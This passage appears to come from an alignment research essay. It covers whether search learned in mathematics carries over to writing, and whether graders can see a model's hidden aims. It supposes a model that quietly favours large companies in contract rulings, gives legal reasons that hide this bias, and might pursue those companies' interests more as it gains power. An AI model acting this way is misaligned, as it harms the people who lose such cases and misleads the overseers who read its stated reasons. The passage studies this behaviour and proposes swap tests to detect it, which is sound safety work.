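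*R²-Write* supports the same conclusion, since it found that reasoning models' habit of backtracking in mathematics had mostly not carried over to writing. Search inside the network could still have carried over. But the models Hanna and Ameisen studied used different mechanisms to choose a grammatical article and to complete a couplet, so even planning may not transfer easily between tasks.

The results in *RL's Razor* suggest that a model later trained on easy stories would keep most of its ability to search in mathematics. The model could then use that ability for an unusually hard story prompt, such as the diary that reads both ways, and rely on stock plots the rest of the time.

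Developers normally train one model on many tasks, so a model could search on a low-pressure task simply because other tasks in the mixture reward search. To measure this transfer directly, researchers could train one copy of a pretrained model on mathematics alone and leave another unchanged, giving neither copy any training on stories. If the first copy more often proposed and rejected plots in its written reasoning, or developed competing plots in its activations, the difference must have come from the mathematics training.

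### Aims that the grader can't see

When many answers would pass, the grade doesn't show which aim guided the model's choice among them. Suppose a model rules on 1,000 contract disputes, and either verdict would pass in 200 of them. It could favour the larger company in all 200 without failing any. Another model could choose the verdict that best fits the settled law and earn the same reward on those cases. Similarly, a model that looks for the best answer and one that settles for any acceptable answer can both pass.

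The first model may have learned from its training text that large companies usually win. Its bias would then be a heuristic, which doesn't require searching for ways to help them. The people who lost those 200 cases would be just as badly off either way. But if the model later gained more power, it might find new ways to help large companies if it was pursuing their interests, whereas with the heuristic it would probably just keep favouring them as before.

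Reading the model's explanations may not reveal the bias. The judges in the war crimes experiment gave legal reasons and didn't mention the defendant's character. Each opinion could have looked sound on its own. Posner makes a similar point about AI systems, whose stated reasons may not be what led to their decisions.

Spamann and Klöhn could detect the influence of sympathy because they changed the defendant and kept the legal question the same. Developers could test a model the same way, by swapping the sizes of the two companies in otherwise identical disputes and counting how often the verdict changes. The test can detect only the influences that someone thinks to vary. Even if it shows that company size affects the rulings, it can't show whether the model is pursuing a goal or following a habit.
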